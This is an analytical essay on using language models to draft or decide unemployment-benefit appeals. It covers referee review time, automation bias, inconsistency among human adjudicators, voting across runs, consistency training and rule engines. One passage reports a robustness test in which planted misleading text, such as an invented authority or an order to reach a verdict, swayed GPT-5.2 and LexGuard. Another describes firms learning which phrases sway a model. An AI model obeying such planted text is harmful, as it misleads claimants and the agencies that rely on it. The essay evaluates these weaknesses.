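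For simple appeals, Shah's objection is right. According to Stanfield, a referee took about 15 minutes to write a very simple determination. A 10-minute review would save five of those minutes, and a 30-minute review would take twice as long as writing the decision. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, makes a similar point in *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent.

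Longer appeals seem to leave the referee more time to review the draft. If the average was three hours, a referee could spend half an hour on the draft and still save two and a half hours. The state's estimate that the tool made the process four times faster would allow 45 minutes per appeal. By contrast, cutting three hours to five minutes would make the process 36 times faster.

How much of this saving remains after a careful review depends on how referees spent the three hours. If they spent most of the time writing the decision letter, the tool can do that work and leave them time to check it. But if they spent it going back through the evidence, they may have to do the same reading to check the draft properly.

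Stanfield said a hearing can last up to five hours. At 150 spoken words a minute, that would produce a transcript of about 45,000 words, which would take three hours to read at 250 words a minute. In a 30-minute review, the referee would have to rely on notes and memory for most of the hearing. A referee has up to 30 days after a hearing to issue the decision, so the memory may not be fresh.

The Home Office figures come from an actual comparison of caseworkers with and without the tool, and they show a much smaller time saving. Caseworkers with summaries still spent about two-thirds as long on each transcript as those without. Their task differed from a Nevada referee's, but the result suggests that people who take the source material seriously save much less than 97% of their time.

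### Whether officials follow the draft

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Driscoll calls it one of the best-documented findings in human factors research but cites no experiment, so the column does not help estimate how often a referee would sign a wrong draft. Driscoll's argument about incentives is more specific to Nevada. Referees have to question an expensive system that their director has publicly championed, and a referee who keeps rejecting its drafts will slow a process designed for speed.

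DETR's procedure for disagreements may add to this pressure because it makes signing a draft easier than rejecting it. When a referee rejects a draft, someone has to revise it and the agency investigates, whereas signing leads to no further steps. The investigations should help DETR find faults in the tool, but they cannot uncover the wrong drafts that referees accepted.

For the same reason, a high rate of agreement between referees and the tool would prove little. Suppose the model produces 1,000 drafts, 100 of them wrong, and referees never change a correct one.

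| How referees respond to wrong drafts | Drafts signed unchanged | Wrong decisions issued |
|---|---|---|
| Sign all of them | 100% | 100 |
| Correct half of them | 95% | 50 |
| Correct all of them | 90% | 0 |

The least careful reviewers agree with the drafts most often, so if an agency reported 98% agreement as evidence of accuracy, the figure might instead reflect how rarely its staff object.

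To find out how well review works, an agency needs drafts it knows are wrong. It could plant errors in some of the drafts for past appeals and count how many the referees correct. The errors should be of different kinds, since a wrong statute number is easier to notice than a missing exhibit. Another group of referees could decide the same appeals without drafts, which would show how much the drafts change decisions.

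The same method could measure consistency. Two groups of referees would watch a recording of the same hearing. One group would receive a draft based on the original transcript, and the other a draft based on an equivalent version, chosen because it led the model to recommend the opposite outcome. If the two groups then signed different decisions more often than referees without drafts disagree among themselves, review would not have eliminated the inconsistency.

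### After the referee has signed

A mistake that the referee misses may be hard to correct later. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, pointed out that a district court cannot replace a referee's judgement on questions of fact with its own. If the model invents a fact and the referee adopts it, the court may be unable to overturn the decision. Matthew Dahl, a researcher at Yale who has studied errors in legal AI tools, said that when a person edits a model's draft, officials or a court may struggle to trace an error to its source.

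The Board of Review can disagree with a referee about the evidence, as it did in Harriet Bundley's case. But when the referee signs a draft that upholds a denial, the Board may decline to hear the appeal, and the claimant then has to go to a court that will largely accept the referee's findings.

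## How consistent human adjudicators are

Amy Perez's condition for using a tool like Nevada's is that it be at least as good as a human. Checking this requires knowing how good humans are. Human adjudicators are inconsistent too, and a supporter of language-model adjudicators can say so in response to every flip rate reported so far. But human inconsistency is hard to measure, because agencies normally give each case to one official and nobody learns what a second official would have decided.

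### Asylum decisions

The best-known evidence comes from US immigration courts, where a judge decides whether an asylum applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag compared judges' grant rates in almost 80,000 cases decided between 2000 and 2004. Among the 23 Los Angeles judges who had each heard at least 50 cases from Chinese applicants, one granted asylum in 9% of these cases and another in 81%. In Miami, the rates for Colombian applicants ranged from 5% to 88%. Clerks assign cases at random within a court, so Ramji-Nogales and colleagues concluded that the outcome depended largely on which judge heard the case.

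Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, dispute this conclusion. They point out that a gap between grant rates is not the same as disagreement. Two judges who each grant half their cases might agree on all of them or on none. If two judges would grant shares *a* and *b* of the same cases, the share on which they agree lies between

|1 − *a* − *b*| and 1 − |*a* − *b*|

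For the two most extreme judges in Los Angeles, this gives 10% to 28%. A large gap therefore proves frequent disagreement if the judges had similar cases. But we can infer little about a typical pair from the most extreme pair out of 23 judges, and the cases may not have been similar, because some judges served in different years or received more cases of a certain kind.

Auerbach and Sobel compared each judge only with a colleague who was sitting in the same court on the day of the first hearing and could have received the case. They used 92,218 applications filed between 2007 and 2014, all from people who had applied before they knew who their judge would be. A statistical model estimated how likely each judge was to grant each application, given recorded details such as nationality, language and filing date. If the two judges' probabilities for one case are *p* and *q*, then

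probability of agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + 2*C*

The covariance *C* represents evidence that both judges would see but the database does not record, such as the strength of the applicant's testimony. It is positive if this evidence would push both judges toward the same decision. Nobody can observe *C* when only one judge decides each case, so Auerbach and Sobel calculated agreement under several assumptions about it.

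| Assumption about the unrecorded evidence | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| It pushes the judges in opposite directions as far as possible | 62.7% |
| It adds nothing to agreement | 73% |
| It adds as much as the recorded details do | 78.2% |
| It adds three times as much | 85.9% |
| It brings the judges together as far as possible | 88.4% |

They prefer an estimate of 78.2%, which is close to what would result if seven of every eight eligible judges decided a case the same way. They conclude that blanket condemnation of these judges is largely unsubstantiated. However, they found less agreement in New York, where six of the 20 busiest judges differed considerably from their colleagues.

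The 78.2% average looks high partly because many courts grant few applications. In West Los Angeles, where 8.8% of applicants received asylum, two judges who each granted asylum at that rate, but never to the same applicant, would still agree on about 82% of cases. About 60% of the applications ended in withdrawal, abandonment or another outcome that was neither a grant nor a denial, and Auerbach and Sobel counted all of these as "not granted". That choice is reasonable, since a judge's reputation may lead an applicant to withdraw, but it means the average doesn't measure how often judges agree on the merits.

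Auerbach and Sobel's figures allow a rough estimate of how often an applicant who won asylum would have lost before another judge. Applicants received asylum in 29.6% of cases, and judges would disagree on 21.8% of cases. If half of those disagreements are cases that only the assigned judge would grant, about 37% of successful applicants would have lost before the alternative judge. The bounds in the table give a range of 20% to 63%. The re-analysis therefore weakens the claim that asylum is a lottery, but outcomes may still depend heavily on which judge is assigned.

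### Disability benefits

Taylor pointed out in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context* that other agencies have long had gaps between officials. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied judges who hear appeals for Social Security disability benefits. According to GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), a judge at the 95th percentile of generosity was as much as 46 percentage points more likely to allow a typical claim than a judge at the 5th. With a gap that large, the two judges would disagree on at least 46% of typical claims. GAO adjusted for measurable differences in the claimants, judges and offices, but the files may have differed in other ways.

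Social Security officials told GAO that the variation was unsurprising because the cases are complex and judges have discretion. More of the agency's decisions now depend on that discretion. The share of disability decisions made at the last two steps of its test, which ask whether the claimant can still do their past work or any other job, rose from 29% in 2000 to 49% in 2014. The gap between judges still narrowed by five points from 2007 to 2015, which officials attributed to training and quality checks.

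In *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) cite two disability judges in one office who granted 89% and 19% of claims. The gap does not prove that either judge is doing bad work. Ho, Marcus and Ray regard some variation as unavoidable when cases depend heavily on facts, but they think a gap this large should prompt an agency to check whether someone has misunderstood its policy.

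### How an agency tests its own judges

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over US veterans' benefits, has reviewed its judges' work for decades. It randomly selected 5% to 10% of draft decisions, and staff lawyers checked them for legal errors before the Board issued them. If the lawyers found an error, they sent the judge a memo so it could be corrected. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used this random selection to compare reviewed and unreviewed decisions among nearly 600,000 cases. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to court or how often the court overturned the Board.

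The Board still reported that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error, the court sent nearly three-quarters of them back, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, in which the Stanford institute SIEPR describes the study. People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so this is not the error rate for all decisions. But the Board's way of counting errors also made its accuracy look better. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) explains that reviewers counted only errors they considered "undebatable", and that most of the review team had to agree before they could report one to the judge.

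A reviewer applying this standard would pass two opposite decisions on the same facts if each was defensible. GAO therefore recommended that the Board study how to assess consistency between its judges. The Board refused, arguing that judges should be independent and that some variation is proper. GAO replied that measuring inconsistency would not force any judge to change a decision. The recommendation was still open in 2025. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) had already found that the Department of Veterans Affairs did not assess consistency, although it acknowledged that equally competent adjudicators could read the same evidence and decide differently.

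An agency that used a figure like the Board's as its human baseline would therefore learn little about consistency. Nevada's requirement that staff judge 90% of the model's decisions correct could have the same weakness if staff accept any defensible draft.

### Why the figures do not compare directly

The 21.8% disagreement between asylum judges and the 6.3% flip rate that Priest found for GPT-5-mini on consumer complaints measure different things. Priest tested a single system, whereas the asylum figure compares two people deciding the same case and so includes variation between decision-makers, which an agency using one model would not have. The asylum data also do not show whether a single judge would decide differently if the applicant had told the same story in other words.

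Auerbach and Sobel distinguish between two kinds of standard, which helps explain the mismatch. A "gold standard" test gives everyone prepared cases and compares their decisions with the expected ones. A "community standard" compares officials with their peers on real cases. Most tests of language models use prepared cases, which may be easier or harder than real ones, while most studies of officials compare peers and so cannot reveal a mistake that all of them make.

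The two tasks also differ in that an asylum judge hears a witness and decides whether to believe them, while Priest's systems read a short text. Disagreement also tends to be lower when few people win, as with the complaints.

A fair comparison would give officials and the model the same files, each in at least two equivalent versions. The officials should come from the pool that decides such claims, and none should see two versions of one case, since they might remember it. The test would also need repeated runs of the model, and positive controls for both the model and the officials. It should report, for each, the probability that a claimant's decision would change if everything legally irrelevant were redrawn at random, including which official gets the file or which run of the model is used.

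Such a test would be feasible. If four referees decided each of 100 appeals, two per version, they would make 400 decisions. At Nevada's average of three hours per decision, that would take 1,200 hours. A sample of this size could distinguish a flip rate of 20% from one of 5%, but not from one of 15%.

In the closest existing experiment, on Polish criminal cases, the order of the evidence changed people's ratings less than GPT-4o's but more than GPT-5.2's.

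### The argument for the more consistent decision-maker

The case for replacing officials with a consistent model can be set out as five premises:

1. Claimants with the same material facts should receive the same decision under the same law.
2. Human officials often fail to achieve this.
3. The model fails less often on the same kind of case.
4. The model is at least as good in every other respect that matters, including accuracy.
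5. The agency must choose between the model and its officials as they now work.

If all five claims are true, the agency should prefer the model. The first is Hart's precept, and courts already hold agencies to a version of it. Evidence from asylum and disability cases supports the second, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The third is plausible but unproven. In Priest's experiment, between 11% and 28% of the complaints that won money would not have won it if written in another style, depending on the system. The corresponding estimate for asylum is 37%, but its range of 20% to 63% overlaps with Priest's results, and the cases are too different for the comparison to be conclusive.

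People will probably disagree most about the fourth premise. A model can be consistent but wrong, as Jev was on some contracts, or too rigid. Consistency is a reason to prefer one of two equally accurate decision-makers, but it cannot make up for denying benefits to eligible people.

The fifth premise is too narrow, because an agency could also train its officials better or give them clearer policy. These measures may not work, as the veterans' study shows, but the narrowing gap between disability judges suggests that they sometimes can.

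### One quirk applied to everyone

Even if a model makes fewer mistakes than officials on average, its mistakes may fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose officials wrongly refuse one eligible claimant in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. An eligible claimant who appeals to a second official then has a one in 100 chance of being refused both times. If a model with the same error rate decides at both stages and repeats its mistakes, the chance is one in ten. The same mistake may also recur in the claimant's next claim, or in another state that bought the same system.

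According to the philosophical argument about scale that Priest cites, the main harm is this repeated exclusion rather than the arbitrariness of a single refusal. That argument concerns private employers and lenders, who can largely choose their own criteria. The objection to arbitrariness is stronger in benefits law, because a statute entitles eligible people to payment and even one arbitrary refusal violates that right.

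A defender can reply that a shared fault is easier to find and correct, because an agency can fix one model for everyone, whereas judges may each have different habits. This reply is good when the fault follows a pattern, such as overlooking a certain kind of exhibit, but weaker when decisions depend on incidental wording, because there may be no single fault to fix. The agency can still limit the damage by having a person or a different model decide the appeal. The three models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested were mostly unstable on different questions, so a second model would probably not repeat all of the first one's mistakes.

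### Whether anyone can be asked why

A colleague or a court can ask a referee to explain a decision. A model's written reasons are a poor substitute for that explanation if they do not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Human adjudicators also often explain their decisions inadequately. According to the US Government Accountability Office, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims sent back about 80% of the Board of Veterans' Appeals decisions that came before it in recent years, most often because the Board had not explained its reasoning adequately. An adjudicator may also not realise that the tone of a letter influenced the decision. An investigator can test a model for this kind of influence by changing one sentence in the file, running it again a hundred times and seeing whether the decision changes, but can't do the same with a human adjudicator, who would remember the file.

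Rerunning a file through a model can show what caused a decision better than questioning a person can, but finding the cause does not justify the decision. If claims containing "I rang" succeed more often than the same claims with "I telephoned", the agency must still give the claimant a legal reason for the result, and someone must take responsibility for giving it.

### Learning which wording wins

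A model that reacts the same way every time is also easier to exploit. A firm that represents thousands of claimants could compare its results, find out which phrases help claims succeed and put them in every letter. Claimants who write their own letters would then be at a disadvantage, even if the model had favoured no group when the agency tested it.

People already adapt to human judges. Auerbach and Sobel excluded applicants who sought asylum only after their court case had begun, because these applicants usually know who their judge is and may decide whether to apply on that basis. In disability appeals, GAO found that claimants with a representative won at nearly three times the rate of those without one, though representatives may also choose stronger cases. Some of what representatives know is worth sharing with claimants. If claimants learn to state when they telephoned the supervisor,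 for example, the agency receives a material fact.

The reply leaves part of the problem unsolved. A phrase that sways a model could work in every case the agency decides, whereas knowing one judge's preferences helps only in that judge's cases. The agency would have to keep testing the phrases that appear in successful claims, because a flip rate measured before launch is based on letters from people who had not yet learned which phrases sway the model.

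## Voting, formal rules and other remedies

An agency whose model decides equivalent files differently can run each file many times and issue the most common decision, or train the model to give equivalent texts the same answer. It can also limit the model to finding the facts and have a conventional program apply the law. Priest tried rewriting every file in a standard style, but this barely made individual decisions more consistent.

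### Taking a vote

If a model is right in more than half of its runs, and its mistakes in different runs are unrelated, a majority vote becomes more reliable with more runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a vote over 40 runs raised an older model's accuracy on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Voting across repeated runs works well for mathematics problems because the wrong answers vary. The right number can be the most common answer even if the model finds it in only 30% of its runs, provided the other answers all differ. A decision to grant or deny has only one possible wrong answer, so voting selects the right one only if the model reaches it in more than half of its runs.

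The table uses invented probabilities for versions A and B of the missed-shift case, where denial is correct. It compares a single run with the majority vote of nine independent runs.

| Chance of denial in one run (A, B) | Flip rate, one run | Flip rate, vote of nine | Wrong decisions, one run | Wrong decisions, vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 70% | 38% | 11% | 25% | 6% |
| 60%, 45% | 51% | 56% | 48% | 44% |
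| 20%, 20% | 32% | 4% | 80% | 98% |

When the model decides correctly in 80% of runs on one version of a case and 70% on the other, it is usually right on both, and voting removes most of the noise. At 60% and 45%, the rewording has changed which decision the model usually reaches, so voting makes the two versions more likely to receive different decisions. With 101 runs instead of nine, the flip rate would reach about 83%. At 20%, the model misreads the case in most runs, and voting makes it consistently wrong.

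Real runs of one model also tend to share their mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives a formula for how many independent votes *N* runs are worth when the errors of any two runs have an average correlation of ρ:

*N*_eff = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

When the correlation between the runs' errors (ρ) is 0.3, eight runs are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, and no number of runs is equivalent to more than 3.3. Giving each run a different problem-solving strategy to make the errors less alike did not help. Voting would also not have corrected Claude Opus 4.6's errors on the spacecraft law, because they recurred in every repeat run.

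Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the same text does not remove the effect of wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models compared answers to ten questions, 20 times each, under two sets of instructions with the same meaning. The majority verdict differed between the two sets in five of the 20 combinations of model and question.

An agency could instead give the model each claim under several wordings of the prompt and take the most common decision. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested ways of combining the scores that a model gave under paraphrased prompts. Taking the most common score produced correlations with human ratings of 0.44 to 0.47 on three datasets. Keeping only the items that received the same score under more than half of the prompts raised the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.63. Some of that gain probably comes from dropping items that are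 hard for anyone to score. An agency cannot drop a claim, but it could send those with split votes to a referee. It would need a stricter threshold, such as eight votes out of nine, because when there are only two possible decisions, one nearly always gets more than half the votes.

A committee of different models is another option. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if more than half of the members give the same verdict on every permitted variation of a text, the committee's verdict cannot change. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's three models were mostly unstable on different questions, so a committee might well make decisions in some close cases more consistent. It would help less when models share a misconception. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong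 option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Giving more weight to confident answers does not seem to solve this. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

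### Training a model to answer equivalent prompts alike

Training tries to remove the effect of wording from the model itself. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, worked with pairs of questions that differed only in whether the person was male or female. The model wrote several answers to each pair, and the training procedure made answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was

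*R* = α*H* + β*F*, with α + β = 1

*H* is the entropy of the symbols in an answer, scaled from 0 to 1. It is higher when the answer uses a wide and even mix of symbols, which the researchers treat as a sign of rich information. *F* is higher when the two answers in a pair have similar entropy.

Researchers trained a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters on questions about jobs and investments. The average gap in entropy between the male and female versions of the questions fell from 0.06 to zero for jobs and from 0.21 to 0.03 for investments. But neither gap was statistically significant before training, so it is unclear how much inconsistency there was to remove.

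The measure also does not account for the meaning of an answer. "The agency believes the worker, not the employer" and "The agency believes the employer, not the worker" contain the same symbols, so they have the same entropy. A model that decides benefits claims could therefore receive the full reward for consistency while deciding equivalent claims in opposite ways.

Rewarding a model for giving the same output is more promising than rewarding it for having the same entropy. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied models that score how well a robot has carried out a written instruction. Averaging the scores over five extra paraphrases of the instruction only partly reduced the effect of wording. Training one model to give equivalent instructions the same score reduced the effect substantially, improved accuracy and required no extra queries when the model was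 in use.

For benefit decisions, the training set would also need pairs in which a material fact changes, because equivalent pairs alone cannot teach a model which differences matter. *Position* (2026) argues for training of this kind, and for models that ignore a user's background where it is irrelevant but still respond to legitimate context.

### Writing the statute as conditions

A rule engine applies the law in place of the language model. The idea goes back to 1986, when Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act 1981 as a computer program, as Simpson and colleagues recount. They wrote it in Prolog, a language in which a programmer states facts and if-then rules and the computer works out what follows. The program treated any statement it could not prove as false, an approach called negation as failure.

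This convention works like a burden of proof, so it suits a closed record but not the earlier stages of a case, when the agency can still ask about missing information.

The 1986 team wrote the rules by hand. Newer systems use language models to help write the rules and to read the case file. They work in three steps:

1. People or a model write the statute as formal conditions, and experts check them against cases with known answers.
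2. A model reads the file and fills in the facts that the conditions mention, ideally with the sentence that supports each one.
3. A rule engine or a solver applies the conditions to those facts. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

For a worker dismissed for missing a shift, the invented statute becomes

deny = *N* ∧ *W* ∧ ¬*G*

*N* means the employer has proved that the worker gave no notice before the shift. *W* means the employer has proved that the worker received a written warning within the previous twelve months about an earlier absence without notice. *G* means the worker has proved good cause for giving no notice. If the expression is false, the agency pays. The engine can work out *N* and *W* from times, dates and the subject of the warning, but a person or a model must supply *G*.

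### The five versions in a rule engine

The first two rows below show the entries a careful reader would make for the missed-shift case. The last two show what happens when the extracting model makes a mistake.

| Version | First notice (shift at 6.00) | Written warning | Good cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 9.10 | 5 March | No | Deny |
| E | 9.10 | None in the file | No | Pay, if the record is closed |
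| B, but the model misses the warning | 9.10 | None in the file | No | Pay |
| B, but the model accepts the car as an excuse | 9.10 | 5 March | Yes | Pay |

The repainted loading doors in version D have no effect because the list has no entry for them. As long as versions A to D produce the same entries, the engine must give the same decision on all four, so repeatability and consistency across wordings are both perfect once the entries have been produced.

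The entries can still differ between versions. Suppose the extracting model gets each of the three conditions wrong on 2% of texts, independently. A denial requires all three to be right, so about 6% of texts would lead to a wrong payment, and two equivalent versions would receive different decisions about 11% of the time. So using an engine does not guarantee a lower flip rate than letting a model decide alone.

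Another risk of Version E is that the model may fill in a required entry even when the information is missing. In one of the published prompts for LexGuard, their system for Chinese criminal law, Chen and colleagues instruct the model to choose "the most reasonable default" when information is insufficient. A benefits system with that instruction might enter a warning that nobody had mentioned. The extractor needs an explicit "not stated" option, which the engine should treat as "not proved" only once the record has closed.

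### LexGuard and misleading text

LexGuard uses language models to turn statutes into conditions, which the researchers test for contradictions and against known cases. Two models then read the case file separately, one told to argue for the prosecution and one for the defence. Each extracts facts and proposes articles of the criminal code. A solver called Z3 rejects any article whose conditions the facts do not meet. If the two sets of facts conflict, Z3 identifies the statements that cannot all be true, and the models return to the text. In an earlier version of the system, which Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, human jurists could take over after three failed attempts.

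In the researchers' test with misleading text, such as an invented legal authority or an order to reach a certain verdict, GPT-5.2 on its own kept its answer in only about 6% of cases. LexGuard, which also runs on GPT-5.2, did so in 26%. When a case changed materially, LexGuard updated its answer about 84% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-5.2 on its own. LexGuard cost about eight cents and took just under two minutes per case.

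The solver always gives the same result for the same input, so it cannot have caused the changes in the other 74% of cases. The misleading text must have altered what the language models passed to the solver or what they wrote afterwards. In LexGuard's handling of the methamphetamine case, for example, the models recorded an arrest as a surrender, and the solver could not detect that this was false.

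These figures are weak evidence about how consistent a good system would be. In the published breakdown by type of attack, LexGuard was right on only about 5% to 11% of cases even before anyone added misleading text. Naming the articles that apply to a criminal case is also harder than choosing between a grant and a denial. A test with harmless rewordings of benefit files could give much better results.

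In another experiment, Chen and colleagues scored how well each system identified the specific offences in a case, penalising both missed and unnecessary articles of law. LexGuard scored 79.0 out of 100, and GPT-5.2 alone scored 69.9. Without the solver, LexGuard scored 61.0. Splitting the work among several models was therefore worse than using one model, unless the solver checked the result against the formal conditions.

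### A commercial engine tested on legal texts

The engine that Simpson and colleagues tested is a product of their own company, Aethis, which is using it in a pilot to prepare immigration assessments for solicitors. The engine gave the expected answer in all 225 scenarios. This is weak evidence of its legal accuracy, because the expected answers came from the same formal rules that the engine was running, and the facts were already labelled.

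They acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the execution of the rules, not whether the system found all the relevant law or turned it into the right conditions.

A second test, which did include extraction, used 949 examples from nine tasks in LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts from each text, and the engine then applied the rule. This combination was right on 900 examples (94.8%), compared with 871 (91.8%) for Sonnet alone and 879 (92.6%) for Claude Opus 4.7 alone.

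The advantage was largest where a rule had several parts. On a set of 47 hearsay questions, the combination got 45 right and Sonnet alone got 35. But Simpson and colleagues had chosen three of the nine tasks, including this one, because those tasks suited the engine, and they had seen the test examples while refining it. On the six tasks they picked at random, the engine's lead over the two Claude models was not statistically significant.

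GPT-5.4 did far worse than the others, with 595 right answers, but the format of the prompt explains much of this. On one task it scored 54% with worked examples in the prompt and 93% without them.

Most of the combination's errors seem to have come from reading the text. Of its 49 mistakes, 46 were on the six random tasks, which mostly ask whether a single clause or post fits a description. On those tasks, the engine does little more than pass on the model's yes or no. On a larger set of 94 hearsay questions, the combination scored 90.4% with Sonnet as the reader and 86.2% with Opus. Both runs used the same rules and questions, so at least four answers depended on which model extracted the facts.

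The company's claim that a compiled set of rules is unaffected by later changes to language models is true when people enter the facts. But when a model extracts them from prose, an unannounced update to that model can change the entries and therefore the decision.

### Checking the notice instead of the decision

Formal rules can also be used to check a decision after a person or another system has made it. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a system built to do this for CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. When a county refuses or stops benefits, it must send the household a notice explaining why. The system checks whether that explanation fits the programme's rules.

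In one case, a county had stopped the benefits of a man who lived alone because his income was too high. His wages of $728.11 a month and unemployment benefits of $1,950.30 came to $2,678.41, above the limit of $2,082 in the system's record. OpenAI's language model o1 translated the rules and the county's explanation into logical statements, and a solver found the rule, the facts and the explanation compatible. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the rule on gross income.

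They repeated this with 50 real cases, each in its original and its reversed form, and the solver classified about 98% of the 100 versions correctly. It was less reliable at naming the right provision, scoring from 0.51 for income cases to 0.83 for citizenship cases on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and superfluous provisions. The test was also easy because the reversed notices contradicted themselves, for example by citing excessive income and then granting benefits. It did not include more likely errors, such as applying the wrong limit.

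A system like this would not detect most flips. Suppose a model denies version A of the missed-shift case because the claimant could have telephoned, and grants version B because the car trouble was good cause. The reason in each notice fits the outcome, so both notices could pass.

The check would be more useful for version E if the model denied the claim and cited a written warning. Even then, the solver only tests whether the statements could all be true, so the denial passes if the record doesn't show whether a warning was given. The solver can find the contradiction only if the system explicitly states that no warning was proved.

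### Terms that still need judgement

In the missed-shift case, someone has to enter whether the claimant had good cause before the engine can apply the rule. Under a statute based on the *Boynton Cab* definition of misconduct, someone would similarly have to enter whether the worker's disregard of the employer's interests was "wilful". If a language model makes that entry, the wording of the file can influence it just as it could influence the whole decision. The formal rule then makes the decision look more precise, although it still depends on the model's judgement.

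An agency could replace the standard with a more definite condition, such as defining good cause for not calling as having no working telephone. Every version of the missed-shift case would then get the same answer, but the agency would also deny a claimant who lay unconscious beside a working telephone until 9 a.m., even though that claimant has an obvious excuse under the statute. The narrower condition would change the law, and a programmer might write it without anyone having approved the change.

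It is safer for the referee to fill in the entries that need judgement. The referee would also have to settle disputes about testimony, such as whether Harriet Bundley telephoned the school, because a rules engine cannot decide whom to believe. The engine could then apply the deadlines, dates and exceptions to the referee's findings. Referees would still disagree about good cause, but their decisions would no longer depend on the wording of a model's draft.

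### A disagreement that people can see

A rule engine also makes extraction mistakes easier to find. A referee can compare the lists of facts extracted from two equivalent files line by line, which is much harder to do with two well-argued drafts. When version B is misread, the lists match except that one includes a warning dated 5 March and the other includes none. The referee can then check the employer's exhibit to see which list is right.

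An agency could look for such differences before it issues a decision by having the model extract the facts from the original file and from a reworded copy. A referee would then check only the entries that differ. This applies voting to individual facts, so each disagreement identifies a specific question for the referee. Like any vote, it would miss an error that the model makes on both texts.

The claimant also benefits if the notice lists the facts the engine used and the evidence for each. A claimant who reads "first notice: 9.10 a.m." can reply with a telephone record showing a call at 5.50, which is much simpler than arguing that different wording would have led the model to another decision.

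## What test runs can show about statutory reasoning

Whichever design an agency chooses, it has to decide whether the system is good enough to use. The usual evidence is a test run, in which the system decides prepared or past cases and someone compares its outputs with the expected decisions. Nevada's contract, for example, requires the tool to make decisions that state workers judge correct 90% of the time. An agency whose system passes may also want to certify that the system applies the statute. Others will rely on that formal finding, including for cases that nobody tested.

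### From a passed test to a finding about the law

The inference from "the system passed" to "the system applies the statute" needs five premises:

1. The test cases represent future cases.
2. The wordings in the test represent future wordings.
3. The right decisions show that the system applied the right rule.
4. The system in use is the one the agency tested.
5. The system behaves in tests as it does in use.

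If any of these five premises is false, a system can pass the test and still misapply the law. If the premises are independent and an agency is 95% sure of each, it can be only 77% sure that all five are true.

### Future cases and future wordings

A system's score depends on the mix of cases in the test. In the March 2026 tests by Simpson and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the English-language requirement for citizenship but made seven errors on the spacecraft law. An agency that saw only the citizenship results would have had no warning of those errors.

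Test results can also be misleading if the system was trained on the test cases, because it may have learned accidental patterns in them and do worse on new ones. The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies, advises them to check that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data.

An agency can answer most of this objection by drawing test cases at random from recent files that the vendor has never seen. This works for common disputes, but the sample may miss rare ones. If a provision decides one appeal in 500, a random sample of 300 appeals has a 55% chance of including none that it decides, so rare provisions need their own test set. The mix of cases may also change after the test, for instance when a recession brings in different claimants or the legislature amends the statute.

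The second premise is harder to ensure, because the same case can take many forms. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Fang and Zheng (2026) gave six models 3,091 pairs of logically equivalent problems, each asking whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The models contradicted themselves on 21% to 29% of the pairs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the most consistent, solved 74% of the original problems but solved both versions in only 61% of the pairs.

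Those rates probably overstate the danger for benefit claims. Some rewrites were sentences no claimant would write, such as a double negative about the existence of "at least one x". Some of the contradictions may also come from ordinary variation between runs. Restructuring the premises, which is closer to what people do when they tell a story differently, produced contradictions in 16% of pairs, about half the rate for renaming terms or rewriting the conclusion.

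Test results also depend on who writes the test versions. In Priest's complaint experiment, the largest source of variation in Jev's probabilities was which of two models did the rewriting. A test that uses one rewriting model therefore samples one style of paraphrase. Agencies can get a wider range of descriptions by asking claimants' advocates, employers and others to describe the same case independently, but these writers cannot anticipate phrases that claimants will adopt later because those phrases seem to win cases.

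### The right decision under the wrong rule

Different rules can produce the same decisions on a set of test cases. The four rules in the table below all differ from the missed-shift statute, yet each gives the correct decision on versions A to E. For each rule, the right-hand column describes a case in which the statute requires payment but the rule leads to a denial.

| Wrong rule the system might follow | Case that exposes it |
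|---|---|
| Any written warning in the past twelve months counts | The warning was for lateness |
| A warning about an earlier absence counts whatever its age | The warning was fourteen months old |
| The warning only has to come before the dismissal | The employer issued it on the morning after the missed shift |
| A late call is never excusable | The claimant was unconscious until 9 a.m. |

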